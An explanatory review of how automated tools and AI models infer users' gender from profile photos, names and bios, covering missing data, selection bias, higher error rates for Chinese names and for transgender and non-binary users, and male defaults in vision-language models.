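The tests of hair length used pictures with a visible face, but about half of Twitter's profile pictures show no human face. For *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues downloaded nearly 15 million profile pictures in March 2023 and checked a random 1,000 by hand. Their percentages work out to 478 pictures with at least part of a human face and 522 without one. They had already left out accounts with Twitter's default picture, so the share of all accounts that show no face must be higher.

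### How often the evidence is missing

Face-detection software is a poor filter for these pictures. The detector that Ricker and colleagues used found a face in 442 of the 478 pictures with a human face, but also in 222 of the 522 without one, mostly because they showed a drawing, an animal or a statue. A third of the 664 pictures that this detector would pass to a gender classifier therefore have no human face. Requiring a larger face doesn't help, since 158 of the 436 pictures that passed that check, or 36%, had no human face.

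Usable names are missing about as often as faces. *Demographics of News Sharing in the U.S. Twittersphere* (2017) cites an earlier study in which 66% of Twitter users had no proper name, and Mueller and Stumme found no usable match in the census list for 53% of the users they studied. If 52% of users have no face and 53% have no usable name, about 28% would have neither if the two were unrelated. The true share is probably higher, because people who hide their name often have a reason to hide their face too.

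On Gab, a largely unmoderated social network, only 47% of users had a link to a profile picture, according to *Inside the Right-Leaning Echo Chambers* (2018). *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (Sultana, Turzo and Bosu, 2022) describes a study that determined gender for only 35% of 4.03 million GitHub users, even after searching for their Google+ profiles by email address.

These losses add up over the steps of a study. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* started with 3 million people who had answered questions. Only about 1 million of them listed a name and a location, and genderComputer could label 622,995, about one in five of the original 3 million. *White, Man, and Highly Followed* (2017) started with about 6 million American Twitter users and dropped 69% of them because they had no picture or had changed it since the first collection, which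 broke the link to the picture. Removing pictures without exactly one recognisable face left labels for about 27% of the original users.

### Discard, abstain, fill in or look elsewhere

Many studies discard users whose name or photo gives little indication of gender. *Who Makes Trends?* (2017) dropped Twitter users whose picture showed no face or several faces. Under that rule, Leslie Hart would have had no label instead of his daughter's. The rule doesn't exclude parents whose picture shows only their child, a source of error reported in *Personality Analysis for Social Media Users using Arabic language* (2024).

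Other programs keep the user in the data and record the gender as unknown, so readers can at least see how many cases are missing. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) found that the name tool gender-guesser does this for most Chinese, Thai, Korean and Indonesian names. *Polarization by Default* (2026) gave X users' bios and posts to two small language models and accepted a label only if both models gave it. If they disagreed, the program added 15 posts and tried again, for up to three rounds. Averaged over all the traits they inferred, the models agreed 79% of the time with bios and 70% without them.

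Abstaining biases the results if a program does it more often for one sex. In the Stack Overflow test, the language model Mistral-7B found only 33% of the names that people had judged to be women's, often because it answered "Neither". A researcher who dropped those answers would lose many of the women. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* let GPT-5 answer "unknown", but the test set had no gender-neutral profiles, for which that answer would be right, so it is hard to know how well the newest models abstain.

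A model that combines several inputs can replace a missing one with an average. If a user has no photo, the program enters the average photo score of everyone else, and the label then depends on the name and bio. This works if missing photos are unrelated to gender. But if women leave out their photo more often than men do, a missing photo is weak evidence that the user is a woman, and the model loses that evidence by using the average.

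The program can also try another source. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* used a second name list whenever the first returned "unknown". For invented usernames, *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* (2020) searched for words such as "girl" or "dude" as well as first names. Its labels matched people's judgements for 490 of 500 usernames. People found no clear sign of gender in 500 other usernames that the program couldn't classify, so a better name tool would probably not have helped much.

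Researchers can label almost everyone if they do enough manual work. Sultana and colleagues describe an earlier study of ten open-source projects in which researchers determined the gender of 4,496 of 4,543 developers (99%). They looked at avatars, then Google+, LinkedIn, Facebook and web searches. But they checked only people whom genderComputer had not labelled male. They could therefore correct men mislabelled as female but not women mislabelled as male, so they probably undercounted women.

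### Faceless workers

The remaining option is to guess. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested what vision-language models do when a picture gives no clear evidence of gender. The researchers used an image generator to make more than 800 pictures of people at work with their faces hidden or missing, and a person removed any picture with visible signs of gender. The pictures were not profile photos and came without a name or bio.

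The researchers showed the pictures, which covered 15 occupations, to four small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters). When the prompt asked what the person was doing, the two Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned gender, but LLaVA described 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners as male.

The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and required a one-word answer. For 12 of the 15 occupations, all four models answered "male" for most of the pictures. The table gives the share of "male" answers for some of the occupations, beside women's share of the American workers in each:

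| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
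| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Make-up artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

The people in the pictures don't exist, so no single answer is wrong, but the answers would be bad guesses about real workers. If 92% of the hairdressers in such pictures were women and the pictures gave no clue to each person's gender, the four models would be right only 11% to 18% of the time, while always answering "female" would be right 92% of the time.

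The models could produce a relevant stereotype and still answer "male". When the prompt asked Qwen2-VL to list its evidence first, it wrote of one florist that flower shops are "typically associated with women", added that the job is not gender-specific, and answered "male". People also tend to treat "male" as the default, as the Stack Overflow crowd workers did with unclear names.

### Associations inside the models

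Marin-Llobet and colleagues wanted to know whether the models associated these pictures with men internally, or only answered as if they did. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, which changes as it passes through the model's layers. The researchers converted these numbers into the form the model uses for words. For each patch, they then found the 20 closest words in a balanced list of female terms, such as "mother", and male terms, such as "father". The patch's score is

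(number of female words − number of male words) / 20.

A patch closest to 14 female words and 6 male ones scores (14 − 6) / 20 = +0.4. The picture's score is the average of the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction. Pictures without people scored close to zero, and adding a visible man or woman moved the score in the expected direction.

For firefighters and construction workers, the score was male from the early layers to the last. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, it was female in the middle of the network, then fell sharply towards the output and sometimes became male. The scores for nurses and make-up artists also peaked before the end, but were high enough to stay female. No occupation had a male score in the middle and mostly "female" answers.

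Two further experiments suggest that the middle-layer associations affect the answers. When the researchers removed the component that separates female words from male ones at one middle layer of Qwen2-VL, "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, with 20 pictures of each. Adding a female component at the middle layers raised "female" answers for three other sets of pictures from about 22% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect.

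These experiments don't identify what weakens the female associations in the later layers. Engineers also can't determine where to fix the model just by finding a sensitive layer. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six layers of another model and found only a weak correlation (0.33) between a layer's effect on the output and how much changing that layer reduced gender bias.

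Training the models to follow instructions and avoid biased answers doesn't seem to have caused the late fall in female associations. A version of Qwen2-VL without that training had the same fall, though it was milder. The fall also seems to be specific to images, because the female association grew stronger towards the output when the researchers entered only the name of a job.

Clothing colour also affected the score. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed only the colour of one item of clothing, from blue to pink. A pink hat roughly halved the male score of construction workers, and pink scrubs more than doubled the female score of nurses. The experiment measured associations inside the model, so it doesn't show how often pink would change a label. But it suggests that details that don't indicate a user's gender could affect the inference when the face is missing.

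The researchers also tried real photographs, with only ten pictures in each group. The scores for construction workers changed across the layers in nearly the same way as they did for the generated pictures (a correlation of 0.90). The correlation for nurses, a group that included doctors, was weaker (0.64) and could be due to chance. This is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to generated images, but it doesn't show how models treat a social media profile picture of a cat or a cartoon.

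### A test on artificial accounts

Alizadeh and colleagues used artificial X accounts that were closer to real profiles, of which 27 remained. Llama-3-8B-Web, the weakest of the three browsing models they tested, labelled no account female. Its accuracy was 41% to 45%, depending on the prompt, which is about the accuracy of labelling everyone male in a set with slightly more women than men.

This could be another male default, but the evidence is weak because the set was tiny and the same model also failed to identify any of the conservative accounts, so it may have been bad at the whole task. With their best prompts, GPT-4o and o3 were right about more than 90% of the same accounts, so a prompt that allows only "Female" or "Male" doesn't make every model output "Male" when a profile has a name or other clues.

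All three models gave answers even for suspended accounts, where they had only the name and picture. A fourth model, Mistral, did too. When the researchers asked it to explain one of its choices, the reply was that it couldn't access individual Twitter accounts.

### When every remaining label is right

Discarding unclear profiles avoids bad guesses, but it can still bias a sample. Suppose a site has 500 women and 500 men, and a program correctly labels 200 of the women and 300 of the men and discards the rest. Women then appear to be 40% of users when they are half.

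If p is women's true share, a the share of women who get a label and b the share of men who do, then

women's share of the labelled users = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The bias depends on the ratio between the share of women who get a label and the share of men who do, not on how many people get a label overall. If half the users are women, a program that labels only 10% of each sex still gives the right answer, 50%, while one that labels 80% of the women and 96% of the men gives 45%.

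The invented site also shows how the other options compare. The program has left 300 women and 200 men unlabelled:

| What the researcher does with them | Counted as women | Counted as men | Women's apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards them or leaves them unclassified | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Counts each as 40% female, the average of the labelled users | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Finds other evidence that correctly labels half of each sex | 350 | 400 | 47% |
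| Labels them all male | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Filling in the average for the missing users gives the same share as discarding them, because it assumes that they are like the others. Labelling them all male raises the error from 10 points to 30. Other evidence helps in this example, but it would help less if the women who hide their names also hid everything else.

Women seem to hide their gender more often in some places. Sultana and colleagues found that women in open-source projects were significantly more likely than men to have gender-neutral profiles. *Privacy and Twitter in Qatar* (2016) notes that women in Qatar tend to make their names anonymous, so its researchers labelled users by hand from their pictures, posts and bios. They were surprised to find that 47% of the people discussing privacy were women. A tool that infers gender from names might have missed many of them.

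Correcting the proportion of women can still leave estimates about women wrong, because labelled women may differ from unlabelled women. Suppose 30% of the labelled women on the invented site have received abuse, against 50% of the unlabelled women, some of whom hid their gender for that reason. The true rate for women is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50% = 42%, but a study of the labelled women would report 30%. Giving each labelled woman more weight would restore women to half the sample but leave the 30% unchanged.

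Studies of open-source software have found such differences, though their direction varies. The earlier GitHub study found that projects accepted less code from women outside the project whose gender was visible than from those with gender-neutral profiles. Sultana and colleagues found the opposite for women on GitHub, but three of the ten projects they studied outside GitHub matched the earlier result. A study that dropped gender-neutral profiles could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often projects accept women's code.

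Selection can also be mistaken for a change over time. Wang and colleagues compared Hillary Clinton's new Twitter followers before and after Donald Trump accused her of playing the "woman card" in April 2016. They could classify only 14,504 of 72,266 new followers in the first week and 11,147 of 54,820 in the second, about 20% each time. Women's share of the classified followers rose by 1.6 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. The same rise would appear even if the mix of new followers had not changed, provided the share with a usable photo went from 20% for both sexes to 21% for women and 19.7% for men. There is no particular reason to think this happened within a week, but the significance test can't rule it out, because it assumes that the followers with usable photos are a random sample of all new followers.

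## Whose names are misread most often?

Programs infer the wrong gender even for many people who use their full real names, and they do so far more often for some groups than others. The best evidence comes from Lockhart and colleagues, who compared the labels from four tools with the genders that scholars reported for themselves. Chinese women had one of the highest error rates.

### A survey of 19,924 scholars

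Lockhart and colleagues emailed 139,882 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication, and 19,924 of them, about one in seven, took the survey. Respondents could say that they were a man, a woman or non-binary, or describe their gender in their own words. The researchers then ran the authors' names through Genderize.io, M3 and two packages for the programming language R, gender and predictrace. The names came from Web of Science, a database of publications that stores them in plain Latin letters. The researchers gave M3 no photos or bios, but they gave Genderize.io the country of the author's institution where the database listed one.

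Genderize.io mislabelled 4.6% of the people it classified, and the gender package, the best of the four tools, mislabelled 4.4%. Genderize.io mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men, which works out to about 2% of men and 6.5% of women given the size of each group. It also mislabelled all the non-binary respondents, who were less than 1% of the sample but accounted for about one in six of its mistakes.

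The gaps by origin were larger. Genderize.io mislabelled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. It also did badly on Vietnamese names and, to a lesser extent, Korean ones, but much better on Indian and Japanese names. It mislabelled white and Hispanic scholars less often than most other groups. The other three tools showed the same general pattern, and large differences between groups remained when the researchers accepted only labels with at least 99% confidence.

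Genderize.io probably fails Chinese women more often than the 43% suggests, because Lockhart and colleagues left out anyone the tool did not label. Their gender figures cover 968 Chinese scholars, while their figures for a separate race tool cover 1,157, so Genderize.io probably left about one Chinese scholar in six unlabelled. The same comparison for white scholars gives about one in thirty.

Women made up 76% of the Chinese scholars whom Genderize.io misread and 88% of the Vietnamese ones, but only 46% of the Japanese ones. Lockhart and colleagues conclude that no single correction for "women" will work across groups. The 46% is a share of the mistakes, not an error rate, so it doesn't show that the tool was equally accurate for Japanese men and women. If women were 30% of the Japanese respondents, for example, the tool would have misread women at about twice the rate of men.

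Some differences have no obvious connection with language. Among cisgender respondents, whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth, Genderize.io misread people with disabilities 60% more often than those without, and Lockhart and colleagues don't know why.

### What Latin letters leave out

Lockhart and colleagues use the name Zhang Wei to explain why gender is so hard to infer from Chinese names. 张伟 is a masculine name and 张薇 a feminine one. A Chinese reader can tell them apart by the second character, and a listener by its tone, which falls and rises in the first name (wěi) and stays high in the second (wēi). Pinyin, the standard way to spell Chinese in Latin letters, marks the difference only with an accent, which publishers and databases usually drop. Both names then become "Zhang Wei", and no program can distinguish them by spelling alone.

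Many Chinese given names become identical when written in Pinyin. In *How accurate are gender detection tools in predicting the gender*, Sebo (2022) converted a database of 172,624 gender-labeled Chinese given names to Pinyin and removed duplicates. This left 52,414 entries, even though he kept unisex names twice, once for each gender. He then tested three tools on a random sample of 20,000 entries: the commercial services NamSor and Gender API, and the free program Wiki-Gendersort.

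| Tool | Names tested | Labelled female | Labelled male | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NamSor | Women's | 19.2% | 60.5% | 20.3% |
| NamSor | Men's | 13.7% | 66.5% | 19.8% |
| Gender API | Women's | 22.8% | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Gender API | Men's | 16.5% | 43.3% | 40.2% |
| Wiki-Gendersort | Women's | 10.0% | 9.6% | 80.4% |
| Wiki-Gendersort | Men's | 7.9% | 9.5% | 82.6% |

For each tool, the rows for women's and men's names are nearly the same, so the label depended very little on the gender in the database. NamSor labelled most names male, both women's and men's. Of the names it labelled female, slightly more were men's (1,635) than women's (1,545).

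The unisex names made the test harder than necessary, since a tool that gives the same label to a man and a woman who share a name must get one of them wrong. But they don't explain the result for women, because after Sebo removed all the unisex names he could identify, NamSor still labelled 63.2% of the remaining women's names male and only 16.3% female.

A confidence threshold would not have helped much either, because NamSor's average confidence was 78% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong (83% and 81% for Gender API). When the tools returned nothing for a two-character name, Sebo also tried giving them only the second character, in Pinyin. NamSor then labelled every name, but its wrong labels rose from 6,504 to 8,143.

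The spelling causes only some of the ambiguity. Two bilingual assistants checked 250 of the names for Sebo and judged that 124 had no specific gender. So a tool that used the characters would do better, but many names would probably still be unclear.

People who know Chinese or Korean naming customs may have the same trouble with Latin spellings. In an experiment in *The Legibility Gap*, participants picked scholars for a Facebook campaign, and some then learned what share of their picks were women before making one more choice. Among participants from China and South Korea, learning this raised the share who chose a Western woman from 7.8% to 17.7%, but the share who chose a Chinese or Korean woman only from 8.1% to 9.0%. *The Legibility Gap* attributes the difference to participants being unable to recognise the Asian women's names as women's. That is plausible, but the experiment measured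 whom participants chose, not whether they could tell a scholar's gender.

### Errors by region and country

Sebo's test counts each name once, whether a handful of people have it or a million. Tests on real people give lower error rates. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (Sebo, Shamsi and Wang, 2026) used the published results of marathons in New York, Berlin, Paris, Shanghai, Tokyo, Dubai and Abu Dhabi, which list each runner's name, nationality and self-reported gender. The sample was the fastest women and men from each race, a total of 11,999 people from 137 countries.

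An earlier benchmark gives some idea of how the tools have changed. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, tested five tools in December 2017 on 5,779 names of people, mostly academics, whose gender earlier researchers had looked up on the web. They used NamSor itself to infer which region each name came from. The table covers the three tools that appear in both tests and counts a missing label as an error:

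| Tool | European names, 2017 | Asian names, 2017 | European runners, 2025 | Asian runners, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender API | 2.8% | 17.6% | 2.4% | 18.6% |
| NamSor | 2.7% | 34.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% |
| Genderize.io | 5.1% | 32.8% | 2.4% | 17.3% |

In the 2017 test, the same three tools had error rates of 5% to 10% on African names. The two free or less common tools did worse on Asian names than any tool in the table, and one of them, gender-guesser, failed on 52% of those names.

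NamSor and Genderize.io appear to do much better on Asian names than they did before, but mainly because they now label almost everyone. In 2017, NamSor left about 28% of the Asian names unlabelled and got 9% of the rest wrong. In the marathon test it labelled every runner, so its 12.8% error rate comes entirely from wrong labels. Gender API left 0.3% of all runners unlabelled and Genderize.io 0.1%. Wrong labels may be more common in the marathon test partly because so many of the runners were Chinese, while Santamaría and Mihaljević's Asian names also included others, such as Turkish ones.

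In the marathon sample, NamSor was wrong about 23.3% of the Chinese runners, who were 17% of the sample but accounted for 83% of NamSor's mistakes. Without them, its overall error rate falls from 4.8% to 1.0%. Genderize.io failed on 26.0% of the Chinese runners and Gender API on 27.8%.

These last two figures may be too high. The Shanghai results gave the full name on one line, and Sebo and colleagues took the first word as the given name. Chinese names put the family name first, so if the results followed that order, Gender API and Genderize.io received surnames, which don't indicate gender. NamSor uses both parts of a name, so the order probably affected it less.

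Error rates were also high for runners from other countries. NamSor was wrong about 10.8% of South Korean runners, and the three tools failed on 30% to 50% of those from Singapore, though that group may have had as few as 20 people. Gender API failed on 28% of Ethiopian runners, so high error rates aren't confined to East Asia.

When Sebo and colleagues accepted only labels with at least 90% confidence, NamSor's rate of wrong labels fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but about 21% of the runners were left without a label. They warn that the cutoff mostly removes people from regions where the tools' confidence scores are lower, especially Asia.

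Persian names cause moderate trouble. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) ran names generated by language models through Genderize.io and NamSor, which disagreed on 13.2% of the Persian names and 3.5% of the English ones. Most of the disputed Persian names were rare, archaic or newly coined. In a manual check of 200 names, Genderize.io got about 95% right and NamSor about 86%, the reverse of their ranking in the marathon test. The tool that does best in one comparison may therefore be the wrong choice for another language.

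A space in a two-part given name can affect how accurately a tool infers gender. In *Inferring gender from first names*, VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues (2024) tested Genderize.io and Gender API on 32,968 cancer trial authors. Both tools were right about more than 98% of authors in Germany but fewer than 82% of those in South Korea, China, Singapore and Taiwan, where two-part given names are common. Genderize.io returned no result for two-part names written with a space, but was right about 76% of them when the researchers removed it. Gender API was most accurate with the space, at 84%.

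The tools do not always misread women more often than men. Among the marathon runners, Gender API labelled 12.1% of women male and 4.7% of men female, whereas NamSor's rates were almost equal, at 5.1% and 4.5%. In Santamaría and Mihaljević's test, Genderize.io mislabelled 5.6% of the men it labelled and 4.0% of the women. The finding that Genderize.io misread women 3.5 times as often as men therefore applies to the scholars in Lockhart and colleagues' survey, and may not hold for another sample or another version of the tool.

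### Can more data or a language model help?

Lockhart and colleagues argue that more data can't remove these errors, because the tools are already close to the limit of what can be inferred from names. They give three reasons a name may be uninformative: it is rare, both men and women have it, or writing it in Latin letters removes the information about gender. A longer list of names can help with rare ones. For the other two kinds, it only gives a more precise estimate of the proportion of men and women, and the majority label is still wrong for everyone else with the name, as with Leslie.

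The history of the tools fits this argument fairly well. In November 2023, VanHelene and colleagues ran Genderize.io and Gender API again on the names that Santamaría and Mihaljević had used. They report large gains for both tools, but they give the original accuracy as 80% and 87%, while the counts in the 2018 paper come to 85.7% and 92.1%:

| Tool | Names in its database, January 2018 | Correct, 2017 | Correct, 2023 |
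|---|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 216,286 | 85.7% | 92.5% |
| Gender API | 1,877,787 | 92.1% | 92.8% |

Genderize.io began with a much smaller database than Gender API but caught up with it, while Gender API hardly improved. This would be expected if both were near a ceiling of roughly 93% for this set of names. Mistakes in the reference labels could also be lowering their scores, since nobody had asked these people their gender.

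Language models draw on more information about names than a name list contains, and they can use a surname or country as a clue. *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models* (2024) tested 12 models on the names of Florida voters and found that their accuracy against self-reported gender ranged from 96% to 99%. Accuracy was slightly lower for Asian voters but stayed above 85% for every racial group.

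Chinese names are a better test of Lockhart and colleagues' argument. When Pipal and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on them, the models left most of the names unlabelled, and their accuracy on the rest depended on how clearly the name indicated gender. Where more than 80% of a name's bearers had the same gender, Haiku's label matched the majority gender for 94.4% of the names it labelled and Gemini's for 95.7%, against 80.5% for Genderize.io. The models had evidently learned something about these names that was missing from Genderize.io's data, so there was still room for improvement on clear names.

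The advantage disappeared for the most ambiguous names. Every tool that Pipal and colleagues tested would be right for about 51% to 52% of the people with the names it labelled, and the best possible guesses from names alone would be right for only 55.5%. Both models are small and date from 2025. A stronger model might gain the remaining four points, but any further improvement would require other evidence about the person.

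Gemini also labelled 26% of the 2,069 names that Genderize.io had missed, and chose the majority gender for 88% of the ones it labelled. It was less likely than Genderize.io to label a name female, and identified 41% of the mostly female names in the whole test, compared with 62% for Genderize.io.

Herrero Solana and colleagues found high scores for open models, but those scores are pooled over 195 countries and are a poor guide to accuracy in any one country. Similarly, NamSor's overall error among the marathon runners was only 4.8%, but it was wrong about nearly a quarter of the Chinese runners.

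### From bylines to display names

Nearly all of these tests used names from official or professional records. Scholars sign their articles with a real surname and usually a given name, and marathon runners and doctors register under their own names. Sebo and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sebo of 6,131 doctors in Switzerland, in which NamSor and Gender API had error rates of about 2% when checked against self-reported gender. On social media, people use nicknames, jokes, emoji and names of things, and Lockhart and colleagues expect errors there to be more frequent and harder to predict.

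The difference is clearest in coverage. The three tools labelled at least 99.7% of the marathon runners, while Mueller and Stumme found no usable match in the census list for 53% of Twitter users. Lockhart and colleagues count M3 among the tools with relatively low overall error rates, but it agreed with the annotators only 65% of the time when Fränti and colleagues ran it without photos on ordinary Twitter accounts. The annotators' mistakes explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

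The study of the #MeToo hashtag did check names on Twitter against self-reported gender. Its program misread about 17% of both women and men, well over three times the overall rate in the survey of scholars. The similar rates for women and men are another reason not to assume that a tool will misread women 3.5 times as often as men on a social network. However, the study used a different program and different people, and the published recall figures don't separate users by the language of their names.

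Error rates for particular groups should carry over to other populations better than overall rates do. As Lockhart and colleagues say of their own results, the mix of people differs between populations, but a Chinese woman's name in Latin letters is just as ambiguous on a profile as in a byline. In the marathon results, NamSor was wrong about 23.3% of Chinese runners and 1.0% of everyone else. On a site where everyone used their real name, the same rates would give an overall error of 1.4% if 2% of users were Chinese, and 12% if half were.

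Display names can also contain more information than bylines. A journal prints "Zhang Wei", but a user can write 张薇 on a profile, which keeps the character that marks the name as feminine. According to Santamaría and Mihaljević, in 2018 NamSor could handle names in non-Latin alphabets, Genderize.io and Gender API could do so only partly, and gender-guesser could not. A researcher who converts all display names to plain Latin letters before the lookup, as Mueller and Stumme did with accented names, loses this evidence.

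None of these studies measured errors on display names by language and self-reported gender together. The survey of scholars is good evidence that a tool will do worse on Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean names in Latin letters than on English or Spanish ones, and this very likely holds on social media. It doesn't show what share of the Chinese women on a given platform will get the wrong label. A researcher would have to survey a sample of them to find out.

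## How often are transgender, non-binary and gender-nonconforming users misread?

A program with only two labels is wrong about every non-binary person, as Genderize.io was in the survey of scholars. Such a program can correctly label transgender men and women, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at birth, and gender-nonconforming people, whose looks or behaviour differ from what others expect of a man or a woman. How often it does so is harder to establish, because few tests collect enough detail about people's gender.

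### The labels on X

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues asked X users to look up the gender X had on file for them and report whether it was right. They recruited about 1,500 people through Prolific in November 2023, mostly from Europe and Africa. Their error analysis covers the roughly 720 who didn't report giving X a gender when they signed up. X's label was wrong for 72 of them, or 10%.

| Group | Respondents | Wrong label | Share wrong |
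|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 367 | 47 | 13% |
| Men | 355 | 25 | 7% |
| Women, without people outside the two categories | 339 | 26 | 8% |
| Men, without people outside the two categories | 341 | 13 | 4% |
| Straight | 457 | 24 | 5% |
| Not straight | 266 | 48 | 18% |
| "Cisgender" | 637 | 38 | 6% |
| "Non-cisgender" | 86 | 34 | 40% |

Some of the paper's counts don't add up, and the table corrects two of them. The paper reports 599 correct and 52 wrong labels for 637 cisgender people. The number of wrong labels must be 38, which also brings the total number of wrong labels to 72, as in the other comparisons. The paper also counts 265 people who aren't straight, but 218 correct and 48 wrong labels make 266. Other discrepancies are harder to resolve. The sample is 1,523 people in the abstract but 1,553 in the methods section, and the number of LGBTQ+ respondents is 269 in one sentence but 290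 by the counts in the next. None of these discrepancies is large enough to undermine the contrast between error rates of 6% and 40%.

The paper calls these 86 people "non-cisgender", but it seems to have sorted them by gender expression rather than gender identity. The group could include a cisgender woman who dresses in a masculine way and might leave out a transgender woman with a feminine style, so the 40% figure is not an error rate for transgender people.

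The first four rows of the table give a better idea of how often X mislabels people who identify as neither men nor women. Excluding these people removes 28 of the "women" and 14 of the "men", so those two groups must be based on sex. It also removes 33 wrong labels, which means that X mislabeled 33 of these 42 people, or 79%. They were 6% of the respondents but had 46% of the wrong labels. The other nine may not have minded the label, or they may have been transgender men and women, because "transgender" was one of the possible answers to the question about gender identity.

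These 42 people could also account for most of the 40%. If all of them were among the 86 "non-cisgender" respondents, they received 33 of that group's 34 wrong labels, and the other 44 people received one. X would then have been right about nearly all the gender-nonconforming men and women. The paper doesn't report the overlap, which was probably not complete, but the larger it was, the less of the 40% appearance or behaviour can explain.

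Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also fitted logistic regressions, which estimate how each trait changes the odds of a wrong label. They controlled for age, continent, time spent on X and main topic:

| Trait | Odds of a wrong label, trait entered alone | Odds with all three traits entered |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cisgender expression | 9.7 times higher | 7.4 times higher |
| Female sex | 2.0 times higher | 1.6 times higher (not significant) |
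| Not straight | 3.6 times higher | 1.6 times higher (not significant) |

Much of the apparent effect of sexual orientation therefore seems to come from gender expression. The result for sex is less conclusive, because the estimate fell only from 2.0 to 1.6 and, with just 72 wrong labels, a real difference between women and men could easily go undetected.

*A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier pilot, found wrong gender labels for 21 of 109 Twitter users (19%), including three of the four non-binary users. The researchers recruited participants through Twitter itself, and 61% didn't know whether they had ever given the company their gender. Anyone who had done so and forgotten would make the platform's guesses look more accurate than they are, and the later survey of X users may have the same problem.

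Neither survey can show what caused the errors, because X keeps its method secret. One respondent, whom X had labelled male, posted mainly about research and politics and wondered whether X associated those subjects with men. Her name or the accounts she followed could equally have been the reason.

### Photos of people who state their gender

Tests of face-analysis services isolate the photo. In 2019, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, in *How Computers See Gender*, collected 2,450 Instagram photos, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people use to describe their own gender. They kept only clear photos of a single face and ran them through four commercial services. These are the shares that got the label matching the hashtag:

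| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

The first two columns mostly represent cisgender people, though some transgender people also use #woman or #man. Scheuerman and colleagues entered 0% by definition for #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender, because none of the services had a label that could be right.

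On average, the services misclassified 2% of the people tagged #woman or #man, 13% of the trans women and 30% of the trans men. CU Boulder's press release, *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), put the error rate for transgender people at more than one third. Only Amazon's rate for trans men, 38%, was that high, and the average for trans women and men together was 21%.

Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that accuracy was lower for trans men because the men in the training photos looked more alike than the women did. A tendency to favour one label also explains part of the pattern. Amazon was less accurate for men than for women, both among people tagged #woman or #man and among transgender people. Clarifai was less accurate for women among people tagged #woman or #man, and about equally inaccurate for trans women and trans men. Averaged over the two transgender groups,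 the services were almost equally accurate (76% and 77%), but Amazon's errors fell mostly on trans men. A different threshold could probably have moved some of those errors to trans women without making Amazon any better at recognising either group.

Some mistakes fit the explanation that the systems use hair and make-up as shortcuts for inferring gender, but others don't. Microsoft's image-labelling feature, for example, labelled a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick "woman". By contrast, Microsoft's gender classifier mislabelled a trans man with a beard, and Clarifai, alone among the four services, labelled a woman with a ponytail and a leather jacket male, with a confidence of 0.951.

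Errors like these barely affect a tool's overall accuracy. If 1% of users were transgender, half of them women and half men, the rates above would lower accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points compared with a site that had no transgender users. Yet transgender people would receive almost a tenth of the wrong labels.

The test used clear photos, so the services would probably make more errors on ordinary profile pictures. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) describes a study that compared labels from Face++ with words such as "wife" or "dad" in Twitter bios. The labels matched for 82% of the women and 86% of the men, most of whom were presumably cisgender. There is no comparable figure for transgender users' profile pictures. The people in the Instagram sample had chosen to tag themselves publicly as trans, and trans people who hadn't may be easier or harder to classify.

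The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since these companies have had years to change their products, but newer figures are hard to find. Quaresmini and Zanotti still relied on them in 2025. *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, a recent audit of face-analysis services, is qualitative, so it doesn't provide new error rates. Nobody seems to have repeated the Instagram test on current vision-language models, which can also read a user's bio and may find pronouns there.

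### How users react

In the 2023 survey, about a quarter of respondents were neutral on whether Twitter should assume their gender. Of the rest, 74% said it should not. Respondents also described how they felt about being unable to remove gender from their account, and the researchers rated these written answers from very negative to very positive. Of the answers that weren't neutral, 78% were negative, mostly using words like "wrong" or "concerned".

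The share of neutral answers to this second question is uncertain. The paper reports that 3.9% of respondents were fully neutral and 38.9% had the strongest feelings, but also that only 6% of the non-neutral answers were at either extreme. The researchers probably swapped the first two figures, which would mean that 38.9% of respondents were neutral.

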